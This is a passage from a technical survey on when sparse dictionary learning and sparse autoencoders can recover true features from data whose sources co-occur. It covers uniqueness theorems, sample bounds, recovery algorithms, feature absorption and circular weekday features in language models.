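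We can't do the same to the general atom. If we added a multiple of a₂ to a₁, every text about a cat would need a nonzero "dog" value to cancel the added term. So the general atom can be identifiable even when the specific atom is not.

This algebra also shows that the singleton intersection property is necessary if we assume only k-sparsity. Whenever source j belongs to every support that contains source i, we can add a multiple of aⱼ to aᵢ without making any sample less sparse. Garfinkle and Hillar say they have shown only that their conditions are sufficient. The other conditions, such as the equal number of supports per source and the sample count, may well be stronger than necessary.

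### When the wrong dictionary is sparser

So far the true and altered atoms fit equally well, but the altered atoms can give a sparser representation if the amplitudes of the two features are proportional. Suppose that s₁ = cs₂ whenever "dog" is active, for some fixed c. With t = c, the general source becomes zero in all of those samples, and the single atom a₂ + ca₁ represents both features. If "animal" is active in 300 samples and "dog" in 100 of them, the true dictionary uses 400 nonzero values and the merged one uses 300. Any method that minimizes this count will return the merged dictionary, however much data it has. Researchers call this kind of merging *feature absorption* in sparse autoencoders.

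With enough samples, minimising the total number of nonzero values does recover the true atoms under the conditions of Garfinkle and Hillar. They prove this when each support has more than

(k − 1)·[C(n′, k) + |H|·k·C(n′, k − 1)]

samples, where |H| is the number of supports in H. The example above violates two of their conditions. "Dog" never occurs without "animal", and the joint samples all lie on one line instead of spreading over a plane.

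If the amplitudes vary separately, s₁ = ts₂ almost never holds exactly, and the count of nonzero values is the same for every t. But many methods minimise the sum of absolute values instead, as in the common form of sparse autoencoder training described earlier. This breaks the tie in the wrong direction. Let both atoms have length one, let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them, and let both values be positive. For small positive t, the altered atom has a length of about 1 + ρt. Rescaling it to length one multiplies its source by the same factor, so the sum for a joint sample becomes roughly

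(s₁ − ts₂) + (1 + ρt)s₂ = s₁ + s₂ − (1 − ρ)ts₂.

This is smaller than s₁ + s₂ whenever the two atoms point in different directions. The penalty therefore favours moving the specific atom at least a little towards the general one, even when their amplitudes are not proportional. If the atoms are perpendicular and s₁ = s₂ = 1, fully merging them reduces the sum from 2 to 1.41.

One exception arises when sources can't be negative. The altered general value s₁ − ts₂ must then be at least zero in every sample, so t can't exceed the smallest ratio s₁/s₂ in the data. If "animal" is sometimes very weak while "dog" is strong, that ratio is close to zero, and minimizing the penalty gives an atom close to the true one. But this requires samples in which "dog" occurs almost without "animal".

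### Amplitudes have to vary

When the amplitudes take only a few values, the data may not determine the matrix, even if each source is sometimes active without any given other source. *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (2018) gives an example in which every pair of atoms occurs together with non-negligible probability, but two different dictionaries fit the data. The example uses a block of four atoms, exactly two of which are active in every sample.

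We can build a small case of this kind from four perpendicular atoms of length one. Suppose that every active source equals +1 or −1, and consider the rival atoms

b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄),
b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄),
b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄),
b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄).

Then a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂ and a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄, and the same kind of equation holds for every other pair. Every sample has two active sources under either dictionary, so no amount of further data would help. The supports have the singleton intersection property, but the condition on samples fails. Each pair of sources produces samples in only two directions, while the theorem requires at least seven per pair, any two of them linearly independent.

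If the amplitudes varied continuously, the rival dictionary would fail almost immediately. For example, it needs all four of its atoms, rather than two, to represent a₁ + ½a₂. The same paper also uses k/4 such blocks to construct a number of indistinguishable dictionaries that grows exponentially with k.

### How many samples?

When amplitudes vary freely, identifiability depends on whether each source in every pair is sometimes active without the other. How strongly the two correlate doesn't affect identifiability, but it does affect how much data we need.

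The theorems require very different numbers of samples. The table compares these numbers for the ring of twelve sources and for the larger dictionary used earlier (n = 4,096, k = 40). The last two rows assume that the sources form a ring and that only runs of k neighbours occur.

| Result | Supports that must occur | Samples, n = 12, k = 4 | Samples, n = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, no assumption on rivals | All | 980,100 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
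| Hillar and Sommer, random values | All | 2,475 | 1.3 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, no assumption on rivals | n | 17,832 | 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Random values, restricted rivals | n | 60 | 167,936 |

Garfinkle and Hillar's bound for a ring is n(k − 1)·C(n, k) + n samples. For the larger dictionary this is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹, which no data set will reach, even though only 4,096 different supports have to occur. The bound is this large because of the proof's counting argument. A rival dictionary could in principle explain the samples from a single true support with any of 3 × 10⁹⁶ different supports, so the proof uses enough samples to guarantee that at least k of them share one. For fixed k, the bound grows polynomially in n, but with k = 40 the exponent is 41.

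The count in the last row follows from two of the arguments above. Suppose that k + 1 samples with random values are drawn from each support on the ring, and that any 2k atoms are linearly independent. By the argument of Hillar and Sommer, with probability one, k + 1 of the samples are linearly dependent only if they share a support. The k-dimensional subspaces that contain more than k samples are therefore exactly the spans of the true supports. Wherever these subspaces meet in a single line, that line is spanned by an atom, and the singleton intersection property ensures that every atom can be found this way. This requires (k + 1)n samples, or 41 × 4,096 = 167,936.

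This uniqueness is weaker because it compares A only with alternatives that also use each of their supports for more than k samples and whose supports have the same intersection properties. Aharon and colleagues restricted the alternatives in a similar way. Accepting the weaker uniqueness reduces the required number of samples from an impossible number to one that is small by machine learning standards. The argument also doesn't require every source to belong to the same number of supports.

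How many samples are necessary without such a restriction is an open question. Garfinkle and Hillar report that in simulations with small families of supports, the probability of success approached one very quickly once the number of samples passed a small fraction of their bound. They compare this to the birthday paradox, since some samples usually share a support in a competing solution long before there are enough samples to guarantee it.

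Hillar and Sommer describe an image experiment that also suggests the worst case is too pessimistic. Researchers used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural images to half their dimensions, then learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the recovered sources with the original patches produced the same edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Nobody knows the true sources of natural images, so this is evidence that the recovered sources are stable under compression, not that they are correct.

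Even the smallest count in the table is enough only if the same supports recur. If almost every sample activated a new combination of 40 sources, no support would have 41 samples, however large the data set. Co-occurrence helps here because it concentrates the data on fewer supports.

The more often two sources occur together, the rarer the informative samples, in which only one of them is active. Suppose each source is active in 40 out of every 4,096 samples. If two sources are independent, we expect to see one of them 41 times without the other after about 4,200 samples. If each is present in 75% of the samples where the other is active, this takes about 17,000 samples. At 99% it takes 420,000, and at 99.99% about 42 million.

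Noise makes it harder to use the rare samples in which only one of two sources is active. The theorem with noise assumes that the rival fits every sample to within ε, including these rare ones, but most practical methods minimise the average error over samples. If two sources are active together in 999 of every 1,000 samples in which either is active, a matrix with the wrong pair of directions can fit those 999 perfectly, so its average error may be hardly larger than that of the true matrix.

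## Can practical algorithms recover the matrix without independence?

The uniqueness theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary fits, but no feasible way to find it, since testing every group of k + 1 samples would take far too long. Garfinkle and Hillar know of no efficient procedure for the general problem, and point out that even checking the spark condition is NP-hard. *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2014) argues that learning the dictionary is intractable, even approximately.

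Hardness results concern worst-case data, so an algorithm can still succeed on data whose randomness makes the problem easier. Researchers have usually assumed that the sources are active almost independently of each other.

### From counting nonzeros to adding absolute values

In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) presented what they believed was the first efficient algorithm with a proof of recovery. It applies to square mixtures, where m = n and A is invertible.

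If the N samples are the columns of a matrix X and their sources are the columns of a matrix S, then X = AS. Each row of S lists one source's values across all the samples. Since A is invertible, the rows of X and S span the same space, and we can look for the sparsest vectors in it. A single source has few nonzero values, while a weighted sum of several independent sources has more because they are active in different samples.

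Spielman and colleagues assume that every source is active with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the active values are independent and symmetric around zero. They prove that a constant multiple of n log n samples then determines A, even if a constant fraction of the sources is active in each sample. This is close to the minimum, because when sources are very rarely active, it takes about n log n samples for each one to be active at least once.

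The idea behind the proof doesn't really need independence. As in the two-source ICA example, a mixture of two equally common sources has more nonzero values than either source, unless the two always occur together. But searching for the vector with the fewest nonzeros is a combinatorial problem, so the algorithm minimises the sum of absolute values instead:

minimise ‖wᵀX‖₁ subject to wᵀx₀ = 1,

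where x₀ is one of the samples. The constraint rules out w = 0, and the whole problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If we write z = Aᵀw and let s₀ be the unknown sources of x₀, it becomes

minimise ‖zᵀS‖₁ subject to zᵀs₀ = 1.

All sources have similar totals, so the constrained minimum usually puts all the weight on the largest entry of s₀. Each sample thus yields its strongest source. This works only if one source is clearly the strongest, so a second version of the algorithm replaces x₀ with the sum of two samples. If the two samples share exactly one source, its two values may add up to the largest entry.

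With this replacement, a mixture can have a lower penalty than a single source, even though the true sources are still the sparsest vectors. Suppose that all active values are +1 or −1. Putting all the weight on one source gives a penalty of about Nk/n, since the source is active in that many samples. If we instead spread the weight evenly over the k sources in s₀, a typical sample contains about k²/n of them, and when that number is large, their random signs mostly cancel. The penalty is then about N/√n, which is less than Nk/n once k exceeds √n.

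Spielman and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds with k up to a multiple of √n, given about n² log² n samples, and almost always fails once k exceeds a larger multiple of √(n log n), so its limit is √n up to constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with up to 60 sources and up to 10 active at once, a variant of the algorithm solved nearly every case. K-SVD and online dictionary learning, two popular methods that alternate between estimating the matrix and the sources, sometimes got stuck in local optima even on fairly sparse problems, despite five random restarts.

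Algorithms can exceed the √n limit when the matrix is square. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (2015) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that allows k to be proportional to n, although it also assumes random sources.

### Which samples share a source?

If n exceeds m, A has no inverse, so the rows of X no longer span the sources. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, first find out which samples share a source, and only then estimate the atoms. Their algorithm works in four steps:

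- **Compare pairs of samples.** The inner product of two samples is a sum of terms sₚs′_q(aₚ·a_q). If the samples share no source, every term involves two different atoms, so it is small when the coherence μ is small. The algorithm links two samples if their inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value.
- **Compare triples.** A link shows that two samples share a source but not which one. So the algorithm takes three samples and counts how many others link to all of them. If the three share a source, this count is high, because most samples that contain that source link to all three.
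- **Average.** The triples reveal a cluster of samples for each source. Within a cluster, the algorithm aligns the signs of the shared source and averages the samples. The other sources have mean zero and cancel, which leaves a multiple of one atom.
- **Refine.** Starting from this estimate, it alternates between updating the sources and the matrix, which converges quickly because the starting point is good.

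The table compares these guarantees, with constant factors left out. The third row is for a fixed accuracy.

| Result | Mixture | Largest k | Samples | Supports | Active values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | Square | Proportional to n | n log n | Independent | Independent, symmetric |
| Spielman and colleagues, algorithm | Square | √n | n² log² n | Independent | Independent, symmetric |
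| Arora and colleagues, mild dependence | Overcomplete | Smaller of n^(2/5) and 1/(μ log m) | (n²/k² + nk²) log n | Pairs and triples occur at most a constant factor more often than under independence | Mean zero, independent given the support, never close to zero |
| Arora and colleagues, stronger dependence | Overcomplete | Smaller of n^(1/4) and m^(−ε/2)/√μ | (n²/k²) log n + (nm/k²μ) log n log m | Pairs occur at most m^ε times as often as under independence, triples less than m^(1/4) times | Never close to zero |

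Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues developed two other algorithms for overcomplete dictionaries at about the same time. As Arora and colleagues describe them, *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) requires the active values to be independent and equal to +1 or −1. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013) proves that alternately estimating the sources and the matrix converges if the initial dictionary is good. Both limit k to a small power of m, either m^(1/4) or m^(1/6).

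The sample counts are far more realistic than those in the worst-case theorems. For n = 4,096 and k = 40, the formula in the third row gives about 55 million before constants, against Garfinkle and Hillar's 5 × 10¹⁰¹. But the sparsity limits are severe. With the unknown constants set to one, the limit n^(2/5) is only 28. In 768 dimensions, the limit 1/(μ log m) is about 5 for a dictionary at the Welch bound and less than 1 for a random dictionary.

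### Where near-independence enters the proof

The comparison of triples relies on the supports being nearly independent. Suppose one sample has source 1 but not source 2, a second has source 2 but not source 1, and a third has both, with no other sources in common. No source is in all three, so few other samples should link to all of them. But any sample that contains both sources can link to all three, so the comparison needs such samples to be rare.

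If every source is active in 40 out of 4,096 samples and the two sources are independent, only about one sample in 10,500 contains both. The algorithm classifies three samples as sharing a source if more than a fraction k/(10n) of the other samples link to all three. Here that threshold is about one in 1,000, so the algorithm correctly rejects the triple.

Suppose that each source is active in 75% of the samples where the other is. Both are then active in about 0.73% of samples. With values of +1 or −1, the two contributions to the inner product with the third sample are equally likely to reinforce or cancel each other, so about 0.37% of samples link to all three. That is nearly four times the threshold, so the algorithm wrongly treats the triple as sharing a source. If we ignore the overlap between atoms, this error begins once the co-occurrence rate exceeds 20%.

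To rule out such errors, Arora and colleagues limit how often pairs and triples occur. For a pair, their assumption amounts to

P(j active | i active) ≤ C · P(j active),

where C must not grow as the problem gets larger. This is much weaker than independence, and also weaker than what ICA algorithms need. According to Arora and colleagues, those require any three sources (four in overcomplete mixtures) to be active independently. But for rare features the limit is still low. If a feature is active in 1% of samples and C = 10, it can be active in at most 10% of the samples that contain any other given feature. Co-occurrence of 75% would need C to be about 77.

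Their theorem for stronger dependence allows this factor to grow with m but requires sparser samples. In 768 dimensions, with the constant again set to one, a factor of 77 would bring the largest k below one even for a dictionary at the Welch bound.

Once the clusters are known, dependence between supports causes no problems if each source's positive and negative values cancel in the average, as they still do when source 2 is active in 75% of source 1's samples. If the sources are nonnegative, there is no cancellation, and the average in this example contains 0.75a₂ as well as a₁, assuming typical values equal one. Sparse autoencoders look for nonnegative features, which would therefore cause problems in both steps.

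### Denser samples and reweighted covariances

Later work on overcomplete dictionaries mostly tried to allow more active sources, rather than more dependence between them. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (2015) reports that alternating minimisation appears to break down beyond about √m active sources, and leaves open why it often works from a random start. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) gives an algorithm that goes past √m for some dictionaries, but its running time grows faster than any polynomial. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (2022) introduces SPORADIC, a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers overcomplete dictionaries with the restricted isometry property when the number of active sources, k, is proportional to m up to logarithmic factors. SPORADIC computes the main directions of many reweighted covariance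 matrices.

A simplified calculation shows why reweighting helps and how dependence affects it. If we choose a sample x₀ and weight every sample x by (x·x₀)², samples that share sources with x₀ count for more, so the data should vary most within the span of x₀'s active atoms. We can repeat this for other samples and intersect the spans to find the atoms, as in the uniqueness proofs.

Suppose there are twelve perpendicular atoms and four sources are active at a time, each with a value of +1 or −1 at random. The sample x₀ contains sources 1 to 4. If all combinations of four sources are equally common, the weighted variances in the four main directions of the correct span are 3.5, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.3 (in units of each source's activation probability). The variance along every other atom is 1.1, so the four directions with the largest variances give the correct span.

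If the only supports are runs of four neighbours on a ring, as in the earlier example, the variances within the correct span become 6.4, 2.3, 1.2 and 1.1, while the neighbouring atoms a₅ and a₁₂ each have 1.5. The four largest directions therefore include a₅ and a₁₂ and miss half of the correct span. More samples wouldn't help, even though the ring satisfies the conditions for uniqueness. The example shows that a step that works for random supports can fail for an identifiable dictionary, although it doesn't test SPORADIC itself.

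*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* notes that the efficient algorithms for learning overcomplete dictionaries rely on strong assumptions about both the supports and the values of the sparse coefficients. It asks whether an efficient algorithm could handle essentially arbitrary supports.

### Is the true dictionary a local minimum?

In practice, people usually choose an objective with a sparsity penalty and minimise it from some starting point. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study whether such an objective has a *local minimum*, a point that no small change would improve, at or near the true dictionary when the data contain noise and outliers. This is a weaker guarantee than those in the table, because an algorithm that starts elsewhere may never reach that minimum.

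We can work out the effect of dependence by hand for two sources. Let the atoms have unit length, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the active values have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the supports. We minimise the average of |s₁| + |s₂| subject to an exact fit.

As in the "animal" and "dog" example, we can add a small multiple t of a₁ to a₂ if source 1 changes by −ts₂. Where source 2 is active alone, this adds |ts₂| to the penalty. Where both are active, it raises |s₁| as often as it lowers it, so the average stays the same to first order. Rescaling source 2 by about 1 + ρt, as before, reduces the penalty if t and ρ have opposite signs. The increase outweighs the reduction in both directions exactly when

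r + |ρ| < 1,

where r is the probability that source 1 is active given that source 2 is. The same must hold with the sources swapped.

The more often two sources occur together, therefore, the less their atoms can overlap. If they occur together 80% of the time, the true dictionary is a local minimum at |ρ| = 0.1 but not at |ρ| = 0.3. Even at 0.3, it would still give the fewest nonzeros, because each source is sometimes active alone. In a square mixture, whitening removes this problem by making the atoms of uncorrelated sources perpendicular, and Spielman and colleagues report that such a step helped in their simulations. No transformation can do this for an underdetermined mixture, which has more than m atoms in m dimensions.

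Even when the atoms are perpendicular, they may be only a local minimum of the sparsity penalty. In the earlier ICA example, with uniform amplitudes and 80% co-occurrence, maximising the fourth-order cumulant gave the two diagonals instead of the atoms. Minimising the average absolute value gives the atoms, because it is 0.087 along them and 0.090 along the diagonals. This penalty is lower along the diagonals only when co-occurrence exceeds 88%, whereas the cumulant gives the diagonals above 60%. For values of ±1, the thresholds are 59% for the penalty and 33% for the cumulant. With Gaussian or Laplace amplitudes, neither method switches to the diagonals at any level of co-occurrence. The penalty therefore works with more dependence than ICA does, but not with as much as the uniqueness theorems allow.

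### Optimal dictionaries with nonnegative sources

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) asks what must be true of an optimal solution, whatever process produced the data. The objective is the common sparse autoencoder objective given earlier, with nonnegative coefficients, atoms of length one, and 2λ in place of λ, but Dorrell optimizes the coefficients z directly instead of computing them with an encoder.

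The main result is a condition that every local minimum must satisfy. It considers small changes in which one feature's coefficients take on a little of the other features' patterns, and asks when no such change lowers the objective. For a pair of features i and j, the condition implies that among samples where zᵢ = 0, the largest value of zⱼ must be at least

(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) × (average of zⱼ over all samples),

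where θᵢⱼ is the angle between their atoms. There is also a lower limit, which any pair meets if both features are sometimes inactive together.

Whether a pair passes depends on how strong a feature gets without the other, not on how often that happens. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of samples with a typical value of 1, so its average is 0.01. If the atoms are perpendicular, the pair passes as long as the feature reaches 0.01 in some sample without the other. Two features could therefore occur together 99.9% of the time and still pass.

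The condition always fails for a hierarchy of features unless their atoms coincide. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, then "dog" is zero in every sample without "animal". A true dictionary with separate, coexisting atoms for "animal" and "dog" is therefore not even a local minimum, however much data we have. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the penalty pulled the specific atom towards the general one. Dorrell shows that minimising the objective can avoid the conflict by making the features mutually exclusive, for example with one atom for dogs and another for animals that aren't dogs.

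This pairwise condition is necessary but not sufficient. The full condition is more demanding because it considers all the other features jointly. Dorrell also gives a sufficient test for data in which each feature is active alone at least once and some sample has no active features. With perpendicular atoms, the test divides each feature's average by its value when active alone, and requires these ratios to sum to at most one whichever feature is left out. If 40 features are active in a typical sample, and each feature's value when alone is typical of its values when active, the sum is about 40. The test therefore guarantees nothing at that density, although the dictionary may still satisfy the full condition.

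Frequency does matter once the objective can trade reconstruction error for sparsity. Suppose that two perpendicular atoms have sources equal to 1 when active, that a fraction q of samples contain both, and that a fraction f contain only source 2. Ignore any offset in the decoder. Tilting a₂ towards a₁ by a small angle φ (in radians) saves about 2λφ in each joint sample and adds an error of about φ² in each solo sample. The best angle is therefore roughly

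φ = λq/f.

With λ = 0.001, the tilt is 0.2 degrees when source 1 is active in 80% of source 2's samples, and 5.7 degrees when it is active in 99%. More data of the same kind won't remove the tilt. A smaller penalty will, but it also does less to keep the coefficients sparse.

### Too many atoms

So far the learned dictionary has had the right number of atoms. If it can have more, the true dictionary stops being the best solution even for independent sources. Dorrell shows that adding an atom can lower the objective whenever some sample has a reconstruction error longer than λ. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, so a sample with k perpendicular active atoms has an error of length √k·λ. With two or more active sources, this length exceeds λ, so an extra atom can always lower the objective.

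Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is large enough, giving every data point its own atom is optimal, although samples on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share one. The atoms then describe individual samples rather than common components. Spare atoms are most useful for frequent combinations, because each such atom lowers the penalty in many samples.

A different objective might avoid some of these problems. Dorrell cites a 2023 paper by Hu and Huang that guarantees global recovery without a model of how the data arose, but only by reformulating the problem in terms of the volume of a matrix.

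### Giving joint samples less weight

We can also keep a standard objective and change how much each sample counts. Bobin, Rapin and colleagues (2014), in *Sparsity and adaptivity for the blind separation of partially correlated sources*, start from the observation that samples with large values in several sources can mislead a sparsity penalty. If we knew which samples these were, we could leave them out when estimating the matrix. Their algorithm, Adaptive Morphological Component Analysis (AMCA), tries to learn this along the way. Each round has three main steps:

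- Estimate the sources from the current matrix and set small values to zero.
- Give each sample the weight 1/‖s‖_q, where ‖s‖_q = (|s₁|^q + … + |sₙ|^q)^(1/q), plus a tiny constant in the denominator.
- Estimate the matrix again by weighted least squares.

The exponent q falls from 1 to 0.01, and the threshold for small values also falls. At q = 1, a sample with two sources of size 1 has half the weight of a sample with one. At q = 0.01, the two-source sample's weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. So AMCA starts by using all the samples and ends up relying almost entirely on those with a single active source. The gradual change matters because the first estimates of the sources are poor, and very uneven weights based on them could favour the wrong samples.

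Bobin and colleagues tested AMCA on ten simulated sources in ten mixtures, with 4,096 samples and about 81 spikes per source. They placed a fraction of the spikes at the same positions in all ten sources, with independent amplitudes. When this fraction exceeded 20%, three standard methods could no longer recover all the sources. AMCA kept the average signal-to-distortion ratio above 60 decibels, an error of at most a millionth of the signal's power, until about 80% of the spikes were shared, which left each source with about 16 of its own.

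Large shared spikes reduced the accuracy of the standard methods the most. With 20% of the spikes shared, these methods worked well as long as the shared spikes were less than twice as large as the others, but got rapidly worse beyond that. AMCA stayed above 60 decibels even when the shared spikes were 32 times as large. With 20% sharing, it handled up to about 64 sources before its accuracy fell quickly. As the number of sources grows, independently placed spikes also begin to coincide, which leaves fewer informative samples.

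These tests had almost no noise. When Bobin and colleagues added enough noise to lower the signal-to-noise ratio to 20 decibels, all the methods performed badly. They also separated four kinds of galactic emission in simulated WMAP space telescope data, where the emissions come from similar regions of the sky. The standard methods reached 22 to 28 decibels, and AMCA did almost 10 decibels better at low noise. Its advantage shrank as the noise rose, because only large-scale features still stood out, and these were the most correlated.

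AMCA has no proof of convergence, though it usually converged within a few hundred rounds. It estimates the sources by inverting the matrix, which requires n to be at most m. An overcomplete version would need a sparse decoder to estimate the sources, and it would still need samples in which few sources are active. With 40 features active at a time, there may be no samples with just one active feature, and the weights could only emphasise samples that are somewhat sparser than the rest.

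## What can be recovered when a feature spans several dimensions?

So far, every source has been a single number with a single direction. Some properties seem to need more than one number. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months of the year as points around another. They also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for modular addition, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

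A feature that represents weekdays as points on a circle needs two coordinates, so it takes up two atoms in the model x = As. Almost every sample that mentions a day activates both atoms. As with any two sources that always occur together, we can recover the plane the atoms span from the data, but not the atoms themselves.

The feature's total contribution to a sample, a₁s₁ + a₂s₂, is the same vector whichever axes we choose for the plane. A poor choice may turn the circle into an ellipse, but the days keep their order around it. This ambiguity matters little for weekdays, since Monday is no more natural an axis than Thursday. It would matter more for a feature such as a city's location, if we wanted to separate latitude from longitude.

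### Subspaces instead of atoms

The singleton intersection property fails for both coordinates of the circle. We can still use the arguments behind the published theorems to infer what the data determine, but the result below is not itself a theorem in the literature.

For any source i, let Cᵢ be the set of sources that belong to every support containing i, including i itself. The singleton intersection property requires each Cᵢ to contain only i. Without it, the data determine the span of the atoms in Cᵢ, under two conditions:

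- A is one-to-one on the vectors supported on the union of any two supports that occur.
- The data determine the span of each support. If every support has k sources, it is enough that any 2k atoms are linearly independent, that each support has at least k + 1 samples, and that smaller subspaces contain the active values with probability zero. As before, this compares A only with alternatives that meet the same conditions.

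To see why, take a vector v in the span of every support containing i. We can write v as a combination of the atoms in any one of these supports. Since A is one-to-one on the union of any two supports, all these combinations are the same, so they involve only the atoms that belong to every support containing i, which are the atoms in Cᵢ. As the "animal" and "dog" example showed, sparsity can't narrow the answer any further.

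Suppose a generic matrix mixes seven sources into six measurements. Sources 1 and 2 are the two weekday coordinates, 3 is "animal", 4 is "dog", and 5 to 7 are three topics. Each text mentions a weekday with either an animal or a topic, or a dog (which also activates "animal") with a topic. This gives seven supports of three sources each.

| Source | Supports that contain it | Cᵢ | The data determine |
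|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (weekday) | 123, 125, 126, 127 | 1, 2 | The plane of a₁ and a₂ |
| 3 (animal) | 123, 345, 346, 347 | 3 | The line of a₃ |
| 4 (dog) | 345, 346, 347 | 3, 4 | The plane of a₃ and a₄ |
| 5 (topic) | 125, 345 | 5 | The line of a₅ |

Sources 6 and 7 are like source 5. Four samples per support, 28 in all, are enough. We don't need to know beforehand which sources form a plane. We take every possible intersection of the supports' spans and keep those that aren't jointly spanned by the smaller intersections inside them. Here this leaves two planes and four lines. One of the lines, "animal", lies inside the "dog" plane, so we know the direction of "dog" up to an added multiple of "animal".

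With noise, we may only be able to estimate the plane well, even when the two sources occasionally occur apart. This is because all the samples help to locate the plane, but only the rare samples that contain one source without the other locate the axes.

### Is the weekday plane really a plane?

The second condition assumes that the values vary freely within the plane. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this assumption for weekdays and found seven separate directions rather than a continuous circle.

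Engels and colleagues had reported that the circles represent time continuously, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but adding a clock time turned the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it about as much. Pushing the activation halfway around the circle towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. They also cite evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate.

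When prompts expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed near the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. These prompts therefore didn't fill the gaps between days either.

A sparse model with seven atoms would produce this pattern if one atom were active at a time and its coefficient varied in size. Because the same directions recur across samples, we can recover more than the plane, much as repeated directions let us recover the atoms in the first section's seven-sample example. Two free coordinates would describe the same data with fewer atoms but less sparsely.

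The directions are hard to see in ordinary text because the surrounding words shift all seven days together. In excerpts from the web, the scatter of a single day within the plane was 0.65 times the circle's radius. It fell to 0.23 after Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the mean. In the model x = As, other active atoms probably overlap the weekday plane, and a method has to account for them before it can find the seven directions.

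Weekdays are inherently discrete, so they may be a poor guide to other features. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as colour for later work.

### What known groups add

Once we know the plane of a feature, we can treat its coordinates as a group and count active groups instead of active sources. Suppose n sources fall into groups of d, and at most b groups are active in a sample, so k = bd. Such a source vector is *block-sparse*. Eldar and Mishali show that x determines every such vector if and only if A maps no nonzero vector with at most 2b active groups to zero. This is the earlier condition on differences between sparse vectors, applied to groups.

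They illustrate the advantage with six atoms in four dimensions:

a₁ = (−1, 0, 0, 0), a₂ = (1, 2, 3, 1)/√15,
a₃ = (0, −1, 0, 0), a₄ = (0, 0, −1, 0),
a₅ = (0, 0, 0, −1), a₆ = (1, 3, 1, 1)/√12.

Each row is a group. If any two sources could be active together, some samples would have two explanations, since

√15a₂ − √12a₆ = a₃ − 2a₄ = (0, −1, 2, 0).

If only one group can be active at a time, the explanation on the left is impossible because it uses atoms from two groups. No other pair of explanations produces the same sample, so every sample determines its sources.

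The *block RIP* is the restricted isometry property required to hold only for block-sparse vectors. For two active sources in this example, the ordinary constant δ₂ is 0.866, because a₃ and a₆ are nearly parallel. The block constant is only 0.289, because a₃ and a₆ belong to different groups and are never the only two active sources in a sample.

To recover the sources, Eldar and Mishali minimise the sum of the groups' lengths, where the length of a group is the square root of the sum of its squared values. This is a convex problem that standard software can solve. They prove that it gives the right answer if the block constant for 2b groups is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. With measurement error of length at most ε, the error in the sources is at most

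4√(1 + δ) ε / (1 − (1 + √2)δ),

where δ is that constant. For δ = 0.2 this is 8.5ε. In the six-atom example the constant is at least 0.966, so each sample determines its sources, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the convex method will find them.

The method suits features whose axes we can't identify. Rotating the axes within a group doesn't change the group's length, so any perpendicular axes of unit length work equally well. A penalty on the sum of absolute values does depend on the axes. For a point on the unit circle, that sum is 1 if the point lies on an axis and 1.41 if it lies halfway between two.

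Knowing the groups also greatly reduces the number of possible supports. The table gives the counts for the two dictionary sizes used earlier, with the same number of active sources in every row.

| Sources per group | Supports, n = 12, k = 4 | Supports, n = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no groups) | 495 | 3 × 10⁹⁶ |
| 2 | 15 | 6 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 4 | 3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 8 | – | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Fewer supports make stable recovery easier. For the larger dictionary, the sum k + ln L in the theorem of Blumensath and Davies, where L is the number of supports, falls from 262 without groups to 150 with pairs and 66 with groups of eight. Uniqueness still requires at least 80 dimensions, because two supports that share no sources together involve 80 atoms.

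Eldar and Mishali assume the subspaces and their atoms are known, so their results don't help us find the groups or the mixing matrix.

### Groups that are independent of each other

*Independent subspace analysis* (ISA) learns the groups from the data. It extends ICA by allowing sources within a group to depend on one another, but the groups must be independent of each other.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000), in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, applied the idea to photographs. They looked for subspaces that make the lengths of an image's projections onto them as independent as possible. Each length responded to a feature regardless of its phase or small shifts in its position, as complex cells in the visual cortex do. For a weekday circle, the length of the projection would indicate whether a text mentions a day, and the angle would indicate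 which one.

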